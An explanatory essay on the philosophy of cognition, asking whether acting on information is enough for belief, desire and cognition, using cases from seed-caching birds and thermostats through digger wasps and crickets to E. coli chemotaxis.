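# Cognition, Belief and Desire: Is Acting on Information Enough?

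## The two questions, and what belief, desire and sensing mean here

A bird that hides seeds can find them again months later. Some species keep track of hundreds or thousands of hiding places and generally do not return to one they have already emptied. The bird cannot see a buried seed, so something inside it must carry information about where the seed is, and that information guides where it flies. Many people would go further and say that the bird has something like a belief that there is a seed under that pine and something like a desire to eat it.

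Philosophers of mind have long argued about that step, as have researchers in comparative cognition, the scientific study of mental capacities across animal species. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that no creature without language can believe anything, while some biologists find cognition in every living cell. "Cognition" usually covers perceiving, learning, remembering, deciding and the like, but it has no generally accepted definition. This is one reason the argument about the bird is harder to assess than it looks.

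### Two questions

The necessity question is whether a system must have belief-like and desire-like states to be cognitive. The sufficiency question is whether information-guided action is enough to make a system cognitive. Information-guided action is behaviour that varies with the system's surroundings because the system picks up something about them.

| Must a cognitive system have belief-like and desire-like states? | Is information-guided action enough for cognition? | Resulting position |
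|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Everything that acts on information is cognitive, and so must have belief-like and desire-like states, however simple it is. |
| Yes | No | Cognition starts only where such states do, and many creatures act on information without it. |
| No | Yes | Acting on information is already cognition; beliefs and desires are a special development within it. |
| No | No | Something else marks cognition, perhaps learning or flexibility. |

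Answering yes to both questions generalizes the argument about the bird, and a single system that acts on information without having belief-like states would refute it. We can't use the bird to choose between the four positions, because it plausibly has everything that anyone might require. We need simpler systems for that, and with them it matters a good deal what we mean by "belief", "desire" and "sensing".

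### Sensing and representing

When dust gets into someone's nose, nerves in the lining respond and the person sneezes. The nerve activity covaries with the dust, meaning that it usually occurs when dust is there and not otherwise, so an observer could infer one from the other. Covariation is the weakest notion of information, and it is common in nature. Tree rings, for example, covary with the tree's age. Mere sensing adds only that the covarying state is inside a system and triggers a response, with the system making no further use of it.

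A representation is an internal state that stands for something being so, and it can therefore be wrong. If a tree fails to lay down a ring in a bad year, the person counting the rings gets its age wrong, but the rings themselves are not mistaken. The philosopher Fred Dretske used the idea of function to explain how a representation can be wrong, in an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) summarises. On this account, an organism represents P if it contains a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only when P holds, and the subsystem is in that state. The subsystem can be in that state when P is false, in which case it is failing to perform its function.

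Dretske's theory applies even to certain marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims away from the surface, where the oxygen is toxic to it. The magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-poor water is. If someone held a strong enough magnet above a dish of these bacteria, the bacteria could swim up into the oxygen, and their internal magnets would misrepresent where the oxygen-poor water is.

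So a system may represent things, and get them wrong, without believing anything, which is what Dretske concluded about these bacteria. He suggested that belief requires an integrated set of such indicator systems, acquired partly through associative learning (learning what goes with what) and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded the question of exactly how rich the set must be as only a dispute about terminology.

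### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers use "belief" for much more than creeds and opinions. A woman who takes there to be a mug on her desk believes there is one, even if she never thinks about it. For animals and machines, the useful approach is to ask what such a state does. A belief-like state represents how things are and can guide action towards different goals.

The part about different goals matters most. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and does not want to get wet. Someone with the same belief about the weather who enjoys getting soaked leaves the umbrella at home. A belief is therefore not tied to any single behaviour, and a state that could only ever trigger one response would not function as a belief.

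Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a similar account of desire, in which a state is a desire because of how it combines with belief to produce action, whatever it feels like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives two versions of the idea. On the simple version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, since a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but may not want to. On the more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. If this definition is right, a system without belief-like states has no desires, however hard it seems to be striving. A desire-like state is therefore one that sets an outcome for the system to bring about and selects actions in light of belief-like states.

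This is the most widely held approach, but it has rivals. Galen Strawson ties desire to dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure. Timothy Schroeder ties it to reward-based learning, which has the odd-sounding implication that a creature unable to move or feel could still want things. Others hold that to desire something is to believe that it is good, or for it to appear good. Rats are a problem for these views because a rat seems to want to get away from a cat but does not seem to represent anything as good.

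Philosophers also commonly separate belief-like from desire-like attitudes by their direction of fit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. A belief should match the world. If another animal has taken the seed, the bird's belief is false and should change. With a desire, the world should change to match it, so a bird that wants a seed and has none has made no mistake.

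Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, a short piece on his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, rejects the second half of this. He thinks a desire represents an action or outcome with some degree of pleasure built into the representation, and that pleasure represents adaptive value. A desire can then be incorrect, much as a belief can, if the thing is worth less to the animal than the pleasure indicates. Carruthers assigns the world-to-mind direction instead to the intention that results from a decision, and to raw urges to move, which usually play no part in deciding. Desires still combine with beliefs to settle what to do, so the definition by role is mostly unaffected by his objection. But if he is right, we can't identify an animal's desire-like states just by asking which of its states could not be mistaken.

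### Two ways to organise an animal

Carruthers had in 2004 contrasted two architectures, and the contrast gives the necessity question something definite to be about.

In a fixed-program architecture, a bodily state and a perception together set off a ready-made routine, and perception then steers the details. For example, a butterfly ready to lay her eggs uses her eyes to land neatly on a leaf. Carruthers denies that this is enough for a mind, even if the routine is a habit that the animal has learned through conditioning.

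In a belief-desire architecture, perception feeds belief states, which combine with desire states to select one of the actions the animal can perform. How they combine depends on the contents of both. The animal can then use its record of where a seed lies to pursue whatever it wants, which makes its behavior considerably more flexible. With twenty goals and a thousand remembered facts, it can form 20,000 pairings from 1,020 stored items, because the pairings don't have to be set up in advance.

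Carruthers wants his readers to take the belief-desire architecture literally. It is not enough, he argues, that an observer can predict the animal by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance"), because one can do that with quite rigid behaviour too. He requires that:

- belief states and desire states are really distinct inside the animal, with beliefs guiding action and desires motivating it;
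- the states are discrete, and have a structure that reflects what they are about;
- they interact as they do because of that structure.

To illustrate the demand for structure, suppose the bird has stored the beliefs *seed, under the pine* and *water, behind the barn*, and it now wants *seed*. The desire shares the element *seed* with the first belief, so that belief guides where the bird flies. An animal might conceivably do without shared elements. Its internal states for "seed under the pine" and "seed behind the barn" could have nothing in common, like two warning lamps on a dashboard. It would then need a new state for every new fact, and a separate connection from that state to each thing it might do about the fact.

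Mental representations can have structure in this sense without being sentences in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives maps as an example, since a map-making system that can show the river north of the mountain can normally also show the mountain north of the river.

By this standard, the seed-hiding bird offers decent evidence of something belief-like. If finding food merely strengthened a habit of visiting the spot, the bird should return to an emptied cache, and generally it does not. It seems to keep a record and revise it. The evidence for desire is weaker, and would be better if the bird also used the same record for some purpose besides feeding. Carruthers holds that such birds meet the standard, and argues that even honeybees do.

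A creature with a belief-desire architecture need not use it for everything it does, such as sneezing. Carruthers, in *Which actions?*, lists a good deal of human behaviour that does not come from decisions based on beliefs and desires, including habits, turning to run from a sudden threat, and a tennis return that begins before the player is conscious of where the ball is going. These cases show that the necessity question is ambiguous. It could be about whether a cognitive *system* must have belief-like and desire-like states somewhere in it, or whether every cognitive *process* must involve them. The requirement on systems is much easier to defend. The tennis player meets it, but her return of serve fails the requirement on processes, and it would be strange to say that such skilled perception falls outside cognitive science.

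### Where definitions of cognition draw the line

Ulric Neisser, whose 1967 textbook popularised the name "cognitive psychology", used "cognition" for all the processes that transform, reduce, elaborate, store, recover and use sensory input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) reports that cognition is commonly understood as whatever allows flexible, goal-oriented behaviour through information processing. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, adopt the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth's definition, which covers all processes of acquiring, storing and using information from the environment. They conclude that all life engages in cognition.

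These definitions sound alike but give different results in particular cases. The butterfly's nervous system transforms visual input and uses it to land, so on a literal reading of Neisser her landing involves cognition. If cognition requires flexibility, it is doubtful that her landing qualifies. For Lyon and Cheng, a bacterium that compares the chemicals around it now with those of a moment ago is cognitive, and some authors look to bacteria for minimal cognition, the simplest organisation that counts as cognitive. Yet *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?*, a systematic review of research on non-human animals, also follows Shettleworth and restricts cognition to *neural* processing of information, which excludes all bacteria and plants.

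More careful wording would probably not fix this. Facchin, in *Why can’t we say what cognition is*, argues that cognitive science has split into competing research traditions, which variously define cognition as symbol manipulation, computation in neural networks, the dynamics of a self-organising system, or prediction. What counts as cognitive depends largely on which cases one treats as central. If they are playing checkers and understanding language, only some mammals and maybe some computers are cognitive. If they are perceiving and moving, all multicellular animals are, and arguably plants, single cells and simple robots too. Facchin sees no present grounds for preferring one tradition's definition to another's, and complains that philosophers often fall back on intuition. Bermúdez and Shapiro, for example, assert with hardly any argument that cognition must involve representations.

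That complaint bears directly on the necessity question. Neither belief nor desire appears in any of the definitions above. "Goal-oriented" comes closest, but the goal could be either an outcome that the system represents or just a condition that its behaviour tends to reach. Anyone who thinks that cognition requires belief-like and desire-like states therefore has to argue for that claim, because it isn't part of the definitions in common use.

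### Mind, cognition and consciousness

Some of the disagreement is about words. In 2004 Carruthers asked what it takes to have a *mind*, while Lyon and Cheng ask about *cognition*. He can deny that an animal running only on fixed programs has a mind, and they can call the same animal cognitive without contradicting him. The usage of "cognition" and "cognitive" also varies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animal cognition, the study of cognition covers everything that philosophers discuss under "mind". In writing on propositional attitudes, "cognitive" can mean only the belief-like attitudes, while the desire-like ones are called "conative", so a desire is not a cognitive state in this usage.

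Two authors disagree about an animal if they would expect different results from some experiment, such as one that changes what the animal wants but not what it knows. If they agree about everything it does and how it is organised internally, their dispute is most likely about the meaning of a word.

Whether any of these creatures is conscious is a separate question. Carruthers credits bees with beliefs and desires, but he argued in a 2019 book that it makes no sense to keep asking whether animals are conscious, because they lack an equivalent of the human "global workspace", the network that broadcasts information across the brain. Strawson would reject the separation, since he holds that nothing can be a belief or a desire about anything without consciousness. But the definitions of belief and desire by their roles concern what a state does, and an experimenter can investigate that without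 first finding out whether bees are conscious.

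## Thermostats and digger wasps

A traditional room thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends as the temperature changes, and at a certain point it opens or closes a switch that controls the furnace. A typical thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above, and does nothing in between.

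This is about the simplest kind of information-guided action. On Dretske's account of function, the strip even represents the temperature, since the manufacturer installed it to indicate the temperature. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the strip misrepresents a cold room as warm, and the furnace stays off.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs to thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He gave the thermostat only three beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room be OK. On his account, it signals the furnace when it believes the room is too cold or too hot. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't have to understand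 the concept of cold, because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he insisted on doing so partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy.

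McCarthy did have an example from his own house of how ascribing beliefs to thermostats can be useful. The upstairs was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. He would also say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace, because a repairer needs to distinguish what the device registers from what it can do.

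A heating engineer could draw the same distinction by asking which sensor reads low, so the example gives little support for attributing beliefs. McCarthy's argument is stronger for complicated programs. If a shared computer won't run someone's job, perhaps it "believes" that he has used up his quota, or that he has just had his turn. An engineer can check these guesses without knowing much about the code.

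The philosopher John Searle thought it absurd to say that thermostats have beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the passage in which he calls this his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers. In a 1980 paper he had argued that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats is false. He added that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and that nothing about a piece of metal on the wall corresponds to this.

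The first part of the objection won't persuade anyone who accepts McCarthy's standard, because it assumes what McCarthy disputes. The second part is stronger, because people's beliefs are connected in many ways to their other beliefs and to what they do, while the bent strip is connected only to a switch. The same information can't guide the thermostat towards any other goal, so the state of the strip is not belief-like in the sense used here.

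### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gave the most influential reason for not dismissing the thermostat. There are several ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physics. One can also work from what it was designed to do, as people usually do with computers. The third way is the intentional stance, which, as the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark* explains, Dennett was sometimes willing to take even towards a thermostat. It has three steps:

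- treat the thing as a rational agent;
- work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and its purpose;
- predict that it will do what would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what we do when we say that someone has a belief. Realism likens it to saying that someone has a virus, which is an objective matter of what is inside them. Interpretationism likens it to saying that someone has style or talent, which depends on how well the description fits them. Dennett drew on both views, holding that there are facts about what people believe, but that an observer can find them only by using the intentional stance. On his view, to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail with this strategy.

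He imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, to show that the strategy picks out something real. In the passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, an ordinary person's prediction comes true despite all sorts of physical variation along the way, which would look like a marvel to anyone without the intentional stance. If a woman says on the phone that she will be home for dinner, her husband can predict her arrival without knowing whether she will drive or take a bus. The Martians can calculate either journey, but they miss what the two have in common.

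Dennett argues that people and thermostats differ only in degree. He starts with how little ties a thermostat to temperature. If someone connects the same switching device to a float and a valve, it regulates the water in a tank. Its "beliefs" are only *too low* and *too high*, about whatever it is attached to. If engineers keep adding to it, with a camera that detects shivering people, a way of ordering fuel, and information about the local climate, each addition reduces the number of other jobs the same internal organisation could do. Each also makes a change of surroundings more likely to alter its internal states. Eventually these states fit one sort of environment so closely that we call them representations of it. Dennett doesn't think real belief suddenly appears at any point in this series.

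There may well be no such point, but the two ends could still differ in more than degree. Carruthers could accept every step and still ask when the machine's information becomes available to more than one goal. That would be a change in how the machine is organised, even if it happened gradually.

Another objection, from Carruthers, is that interpretability is too easy a standard to meet, since even rigid behaviour meets it. Dennett's answer to the most trivial cases is that the interpretation must help us make predictions. We could say that a lectern believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there, but this tells us nothing we didn't already know about lecterns. This requirement rules out lecterns, but it is less clear that it rules out thermostats, because the intentional stance does predict what they do, even though a one-line description of the switch predicts it just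 as well.

### Bennett's rule

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who sympathised with Dennett, tried to say when we should prefer the one-line description. He starts from the fact that belief and desire explain behaviour only together. An animal that climbs a tree might want food and think the treetop is edible, want warmth and think there is a fire up there, or want a mate and think there is one in the branches (Bennett, 1990, *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*). An observer can always invent such a pair, so inventing a new one for each action explains nothing.

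Two constraints make it reasonable for an observer to ascribe beliefs and desires to an animal. The beliefs must depend in some regular way on what the animal senses. The desires must stay fairly constant, or change for reasons the observer can detect, such as a large meal. The observer can then predict what the animal will do next, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

Bennett gives a rule for when to ascribe a belief to an animal. If the occasions on which it behaves in a certain way all share a single sensory feature, and that feature explains the behaviour as well as a belief would, we should not ascribe the belief. For example, suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever a certain chemical is in the water. We can describe all this behaviour without mentioning food, so we have no grounds for saying that the creature thinks it is about to get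 some.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, shows how an experimenter could test the rule. An animal gives a particular cry whenever there is a black patch near the middle of a clear sky. The patch may simply trigger the cry, or the animal may think that there is a predator nearby and want its group to be safe. The experimenter varies the circumstances and finds that the animal also gives the cry in response to a rustle, a smell, and dozens of other things that have no sensory features in common. If all they share is that each is evidence of a predator, we need the idea of a predator to say when the animal cries, and this entitles us to include that idea in its belief. But if one faint scent was present every time, the scent triggering the cry is a better explanation than the belief.

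The thermostat fails this test. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett compares two descriptions of a thermostat set to 68 degrees. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room near 68, or that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The second description covers everything the first does, with no mention of a goal. Bennett concludes that attributing beliefs and desires to the thermostat is instructive but false. He would say the same about a chameleon catching a fly if one simple mechanism turned out to link the fly's position to the tongue's movement.

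McCarthy pointed out that thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, and that "it believes that the room is too cold" applies to all of them. The belief description therefore unifies different devices, but Bennett is concerned with whether we need beliefs and desires to unify the behaviour of one system. A household thermostat has only one mechanism, so its behaviour doesn't need unifying.

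The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies might still want to catch them. Bennett agrees if the animal uses the same movement in response to many different clues, but disagrees if one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. Most people would probably agree with him about the second case. The rule also allows many intermediate cases. An animal with three or four mechanisms for finding food satisfies it slightly, and one with thousands satisfies it very well.

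Bennett regards his rule as necessary for belief, but not sufficient. A creature might, by coincidence, have hundreds of mechanisms that all help it get food. Its past success would then give us no reason to expect it to get food in some new way, so "because it wants food" would not explain anything. We need a reason why the mechanisms occur together. Bennett accepts evolution as one such reason and the animal's ability to learn as another.

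### Dretske's learning condition

Dretske thought learning was essential. In a 1988 book, he distinguished between what triggers a movement and what explains why a particular internal state controls that movement. In a thermostat, the bending of the strip triggers the furnace. But the strip controls the furnace because an engineer who knew that the strip indicates temperature wired them together.

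A blue jay that eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick will refuse monarchs afterwards. Some state of the jay's visual system already indicated monarchs before the illness, but only afterwards does that state make the bird avoid them. The state came to control the bird's movement *because* of what it indicates, and this happened within the bird's own life. Dretske proposed that an indicator becomes a belief-like state in just this way. The state then has the function of indicating monarchs, so a jay that refuses a harmless insect painted like a monarch is misrepresenting it.

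In a designed thermostat, the fact that the strip indicates temperature helps to explain the wiring, but only through what the engineer knew and wanted, so the belief that explains the wiring is the engineer's. Dretske treated instinct in a similar way. If natural selection connected an indicator to a movement, the explanation lies in what such indicators did for the animal's ancestors, not in what this animal's own indicator has indicated. The condition doesn't rule out machines as such, since a thermostat could in principle rewire itself based on the results of its actions.

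Learning may not be so important. Bennett imagines animals that never learn but inherit thousands of fine-grained ways of getting food, each suited to different clues. He would bet that no such animals exist, but he finds the idea coherent and thinks we could explain and predict their behaviour by what they want. He says the same about creatures whose designer gave them all of these mechanisms so that they would get food. For Bennett, then, the problem with the thermostat is that it is so simple, not that somebody designed it.

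The learning condition also seems too weak by itself. The jay may have acquired only a habit of turning away from a certain pattern, and Carruthers denies that habits are enough for a mind. Dretske also wanted an integrated set of indicators, which would exclude a bird with only this one. But his account is better at explaining how the content of a state can matter to what an animal does than at explaining whether the animal can use that state for several purposes.

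### The wasp that checks its burrow

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a more interesting case than the thermostat because her behaviour looks thoughtful. She digs a burrow, stings a cricket to paralyse it, and drags it home as food for her grubs. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in as if to check the burrow, comes out, and pulls the cricket inside. In the well-known story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below. The wasp comes out, drags the cricket back to the entrance, and goes in to check again. The experimenter did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

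People usually take the story to show that the wasp follows a fixed program in which finding the cricket at the entrance triggers a visit to the burrow. She registers where the cricket is, but retains nothing from her last inspection that could make her skip the next one. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. Dennett used the story for about thirty years, partly to discuss the fear that humans might be sphexish too.

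The wasp is a good test of whether interpretation lets us attribute beliefs too easily. A rational agent who had just found her burrow empty would not check it forty times, so the intentional stance predicts that the wasp won't either, and according to the story this prediction fails. A determined interpreter could still say that the wasp thinks a parasite may have slipped in while she was fetching the cricket. Bennett's constraints are meant to rule out this sort of ad hoc explanation. The interpreter would have to show that the supposed belief depends on signs of parasites, and not just on where the cricket is.

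Carruthers describes a second wasp, an Australian species that builds a mud tower over her burrow and tops it with a bell, which keeps out a smaller parasitic wasp. She makes the tower three times the length of her body. If someone buries the base while she is building the tower, she keeps going until it is tall enough. But if someone buries it after she has started on the bell, she carries on, and the bell ends up half on the ground, where it is useless. If someone drills a small hole in the neck of the finished tower, she builds another whole tower and bell on top of the hole instead of patching it.

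He explains this with a series of routines, each guided by perception and each with a simple rule for when to stop. Once the wasp finishes a routine, she doesn't go back to it. On his reading, she has no conception of the overall goal and no beliefs about what each part of the structure contributes. The two burials show this best, because she responds to the same disturbance at one stage and not at the next. She seems to use the tower's height to guide a single routine, and can't draw on it later to make the tower serve its purpose.

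### What the experimenters actually saw

The cricket story is much less reliable than its popularity suggests. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and other wasps in her colony were just as stubborn. But he also tried the experiment on another colony of the same species. After two or three trials with the usual result, the wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in a third place, the wasps gave the usual result every time.

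Fabre decided that the wasps that stopped repeating were a clever minority. Keijzer notes that Fabre gave no reason for treating them as the exception, although doing so suited his view that God had given each species fixed instincts. Later experimenters also got mixed results.

| Experimenters | Wasps | Result of moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex*, tested on several days | She pulled the prey straight in after four to seven moves. |
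| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei*, which hunts caterpillars | Wasps repeated the visit up to 20 times before breaking off. |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa*, a related species | Wasps repeated the visit three or four times at most. |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex* wasps, with up to 15 moves each | 12 repeated the visit every time, 10 pulled the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it, and 4 did not finish for other reasons. |

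A 1931 biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described both Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' wasp. The engineer Dean Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from it for his own 1963 book, but he left out the Peckhams' result, so the wasp in his version never varies. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. Dennett, Hofstadter and many others then relied on Wooldridge. Keijzer lists Carruthers's 2004 paper among the works that repeat the anecdote.

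The extra visits may also serve a purpose. Teschner found that some wasps turn round inside the burrow to come out head first and grab the prey. For these wasps, the visit is part of pulling the prey in, and skipping the visit means finding another way to turn. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again probably keeps the prey from getting stuck in the tunnel.

None of this shows that the wasps have beliefs. A wasp could break out of the loop just because her tendency to enter the burrow weakens with each entry, without any record that the burrow is empty. Staying in the loop does not show that she lacks beliefs either, since a person who repeatedly checks the front door can still have beliefs about the lock. The forty trials are a poor basis for any general conclusion about insect minds.

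In another experiment, Baerends and his wife built artificial nests out of plaster so that they could change the number of caterpillars inside. A female of the species they studied looks after several nests at once. She first visits each nest without bringing a caterpillar, apparently to inspect it, and later brings food. What she found when she inspected a nest affected how much food she brought there for the rest of that day, and even on the following day, although she was working on other nests in between.

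This is more than sensing, since something inside the wasp keeps the result of the inspection and guides her long after the stimulus has gone. But she seems to use that record only to supply that nest. Before calling it belief-like, we would want to see her use it for something else as well, perhaps to choose which nest to defend.

### Crickets that sing or keep quiet

Carruthers uses the cricket itself to show that flexible behaviour is not what separates creatures with beliefs from creatures without them, though the debate about *Sphex* can suggest that it is. Male crickets sing to attract females, but the song also attracts predators and parasitic flies that drop their eggs on the singer. Many males therefore wait silently near a singing male and try to intercept the females he attracts. But if an experimenter removes some of the singers, a silent male may start to sing.

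A cricket's choice could depend on his own size and condition, how many of his neighbours are singing, and how loudly. Some mechanism has to combine this information, and that mechanism is a decision process in a loose sense. But it could be an inherited program with a condition in it, roughly *if there are few singers nearby, sing; otherwise wait*. Such a program needs only a switch with several inputs. It doesn't need a separate state that represents where the females are going, or a desire that could combine with that state to produce a third strategy.

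Dennett's strategy still works, since we can predict the cricket fairly well by supposing that he wants to mate and thinks singing is too dangerous. Bennett would probably be unimpressed, because he counts a mechanism as single even when its response varies with a few quantities. Dretske would say that selection wired the cricket, unless the cricket had learned from experience when to sing. A realist like Carruthers would see the evidence quite differently if the cricket also used what he had picked up about his neighbours to find shelter or avoid a fight, without a separate program for each.

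The cricket still acquires information about his surroundings and uses it to choose between two ways of pursuing a mate. This counts as cognition under Shettleworth's definition, and arguably under definitions that require flexible, goal-oriented behaviour. Anyone who calls the cricket cognitive for this reason but accepts Carruthers's explanation of how he does it must answer no to the necessity question.

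## A bacterium following a chemical gradient

Bacteria, unlike wasps and crickets, have no nerve cells, so they are useful for asking how little an organism needs to be cognitive. Biologists know most about *Escherichia coli*, a rod-shaped gut bacterium about two micrometres (two thousandths of a millimetre) long. It swims towards certain sugars and amino acids and away from various harmful substances, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Biologists have identified most of the molecules behind this behaviour, so we don't have to guess at the mechanism as we do with the cricket. People who agree about these molecules still disagree about whether the bacterium is cognitive.

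### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims with about six flagella, stiff filaments that work like propellers, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella push together and the cell swims fairly straight for up to a few seconds, which is called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and then faces a new, random direction. *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, 2006) gives the average change of direction as 60 degrees.

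The bacterium can only change how soon it tumbles, so it can't steer towards anything. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising and more often when the concentration is falling. Runs towards higher concentrations therefore last longer than runs away from them.

A simplified example shows that this is enough. Suppose a bacterium can only move back and forth along a line, and each tumble is equally likely to leave it facing either way. It swims at 20 micrometres a second. Its runs last 1.5 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down it, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. For an average pair of runs, one in each direction:

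- distance up the gradient = 20 × 1.5 = 30 micrometres
- distance down the gradient = 20 × 1 = 20 micrometres
- time = 1.5 + 1 + (2 × 0.1) = 2.7 seconds
- net drift = (30 − 20) / 2.7 ≈ 3.7 micrometres a second

This is less than a fifth of its swimming speed, but it moves the bacterium more than a hundred body lengths up the gradient every minute, even though half of its runs go the wrong way. In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells through a microscope and found that real *E. coli* get most of their advantage from longer runs up the gradient. Runs down the gradient lasted about as long as runs in water with no gradient.

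### Comparing the present with the recent past

For a bacterium to follow a gradient, something in the cell must register whether the concentration is rising or falling. A larger organism could compare the concentration on two sides of its body, but *E. coli* is too small for this to work well. Instead, as it swims, it compares the current concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier.

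Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a close relative. They rapidly mixed the bacteria into a solution containing more attractant, so the concentration rose for every cell at once but was the same in all directions. The bacteria swam smoothly, as if moving up a gradient, and after a while returned to their usual mixture of runs and tumbles. When Macnab and Koshland lowered the concentration instead, the bacteria tumbled.

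The comparison depends on a fast pathway from the receptors to the motors and a slower one that adjusts the receptors. *E. coli* has thousands of receptors. Van Duijn and colleagues give an estimate of 8,000, and Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, gives one of more than 10,000. The process goes like this:

1. Attractant molecules bind to the receptors and make them less active. Repellents make them more active.
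2. Active receptors switch on an enzyme, CheA, which passes phosphate groups to a protein called CheY.
3. CheY carrying a phosphate group (CheY-P) binds to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. More attractant means less CheY-P and longer runs. All this takes milliseconds.
4. Meanwhile, one enzyme (CheR) attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and another (CheB) removes them. The tags make the receptors more active, which gradually cancels out the effect of the attractant. This takes seconds to minutes.

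The number of methyl groups therefore lags behind the concentration outside. This number serves as the bacterium's memory, because a high number means there was a lot of attractant around a few seconds ago.

A short equation shows why the memory makes the cell respond to changes and not to absolute amounts. Let *A* be the activity of the receptors and *m* the number of methyl groups on them. CheR adds methyl groups at a roughly steady rate *r*. CheB needs a phosphate group from CheA to work well, so it removes them at a rate that depends on receptor activity, roughly *bA*, where *b* is a constant. Then:

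d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *bA*

Methylation stops changing only when *A* = *r*/*b*. This value doesn't depend on the concentration of attractant, so in any steady concentration the receptors return to the same activity and the cell to its usual rate of tumbling. Biologists call this perfect adaptation. Engineers call the mechanism integral feedback, because *m* adds up the activity's deviations from its resting level over time. They use it in devices such as industrial temperature controllers.

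When two bacteria reach the same spot, the one that came from a lower concentration of attractant keeps running, while the one that came from a higher concentration soon tumbles. Chemotaxis is therefore more than sensing, because the cell uses a trace of the earlier concentration to determine how it responds to the current one.

It is less clear what this trace or the resulting signal represents, if anything. The attractant had increased in Macnab and Koshland's experiment, so the signal was correct if it stands for *the concentration is rising* but wrong if it stands for *there is more food ahead*. We can't tell from the chemistry alone which description to use.

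### Life, nerves or movement

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela would have called *E. coli* cognitive even if it never moved. They described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and maintains this organisation while adjusting to changes outside. Maturana and Varela counted that adjustment as cognition and concluded that living itself is a process of cognition.

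Van Duijn and colleagues object that this makes the word useless for distinguishing the cognitive processes of a rabbit from those of a carrot. That seems a bit unfair, because a word can apply to all living things and still allow for different kinds, as "metabolism" does. But if being alive already means being cognitive, we learn nothing about chemotaxis in particular from finding out that *E. coli* is cognitive.

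Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators proposed a much stricter criterion for cognition, that the organism have a nervous system. Nerves carry signals quickly and separately from the slow chemistry that keeps an animal alive, so patterns of nervous activity can link the senses to movement without being part of metabolism. Moreno's group argued that bacteria have no such separate system, and that the movements of their flagella amount to changes in metabolic pathways.

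In reply, van Duijn and colleagues compare chemotaxis with *E. coli*'s switch from its usual glucose to lactose. When glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, the bacterium turns on genes for digesting lactose. This changes its metabolism, whereas chemotaxis moves the whole cell to a place where its metabolism has more to use. They also point out that the signalling pathway behind chemotaxis does what Moreno's group thought only nerves could do, since it links sensors to motors quickly and has its own memory. If nerves matter because of what they do, it shouldn't matter that a bacterium does the same thing with proteins. They conclude that the simplest form of cognition is sensorimotor coordination (the coupling of sensing and movement) in a living, self-maintaining organism.

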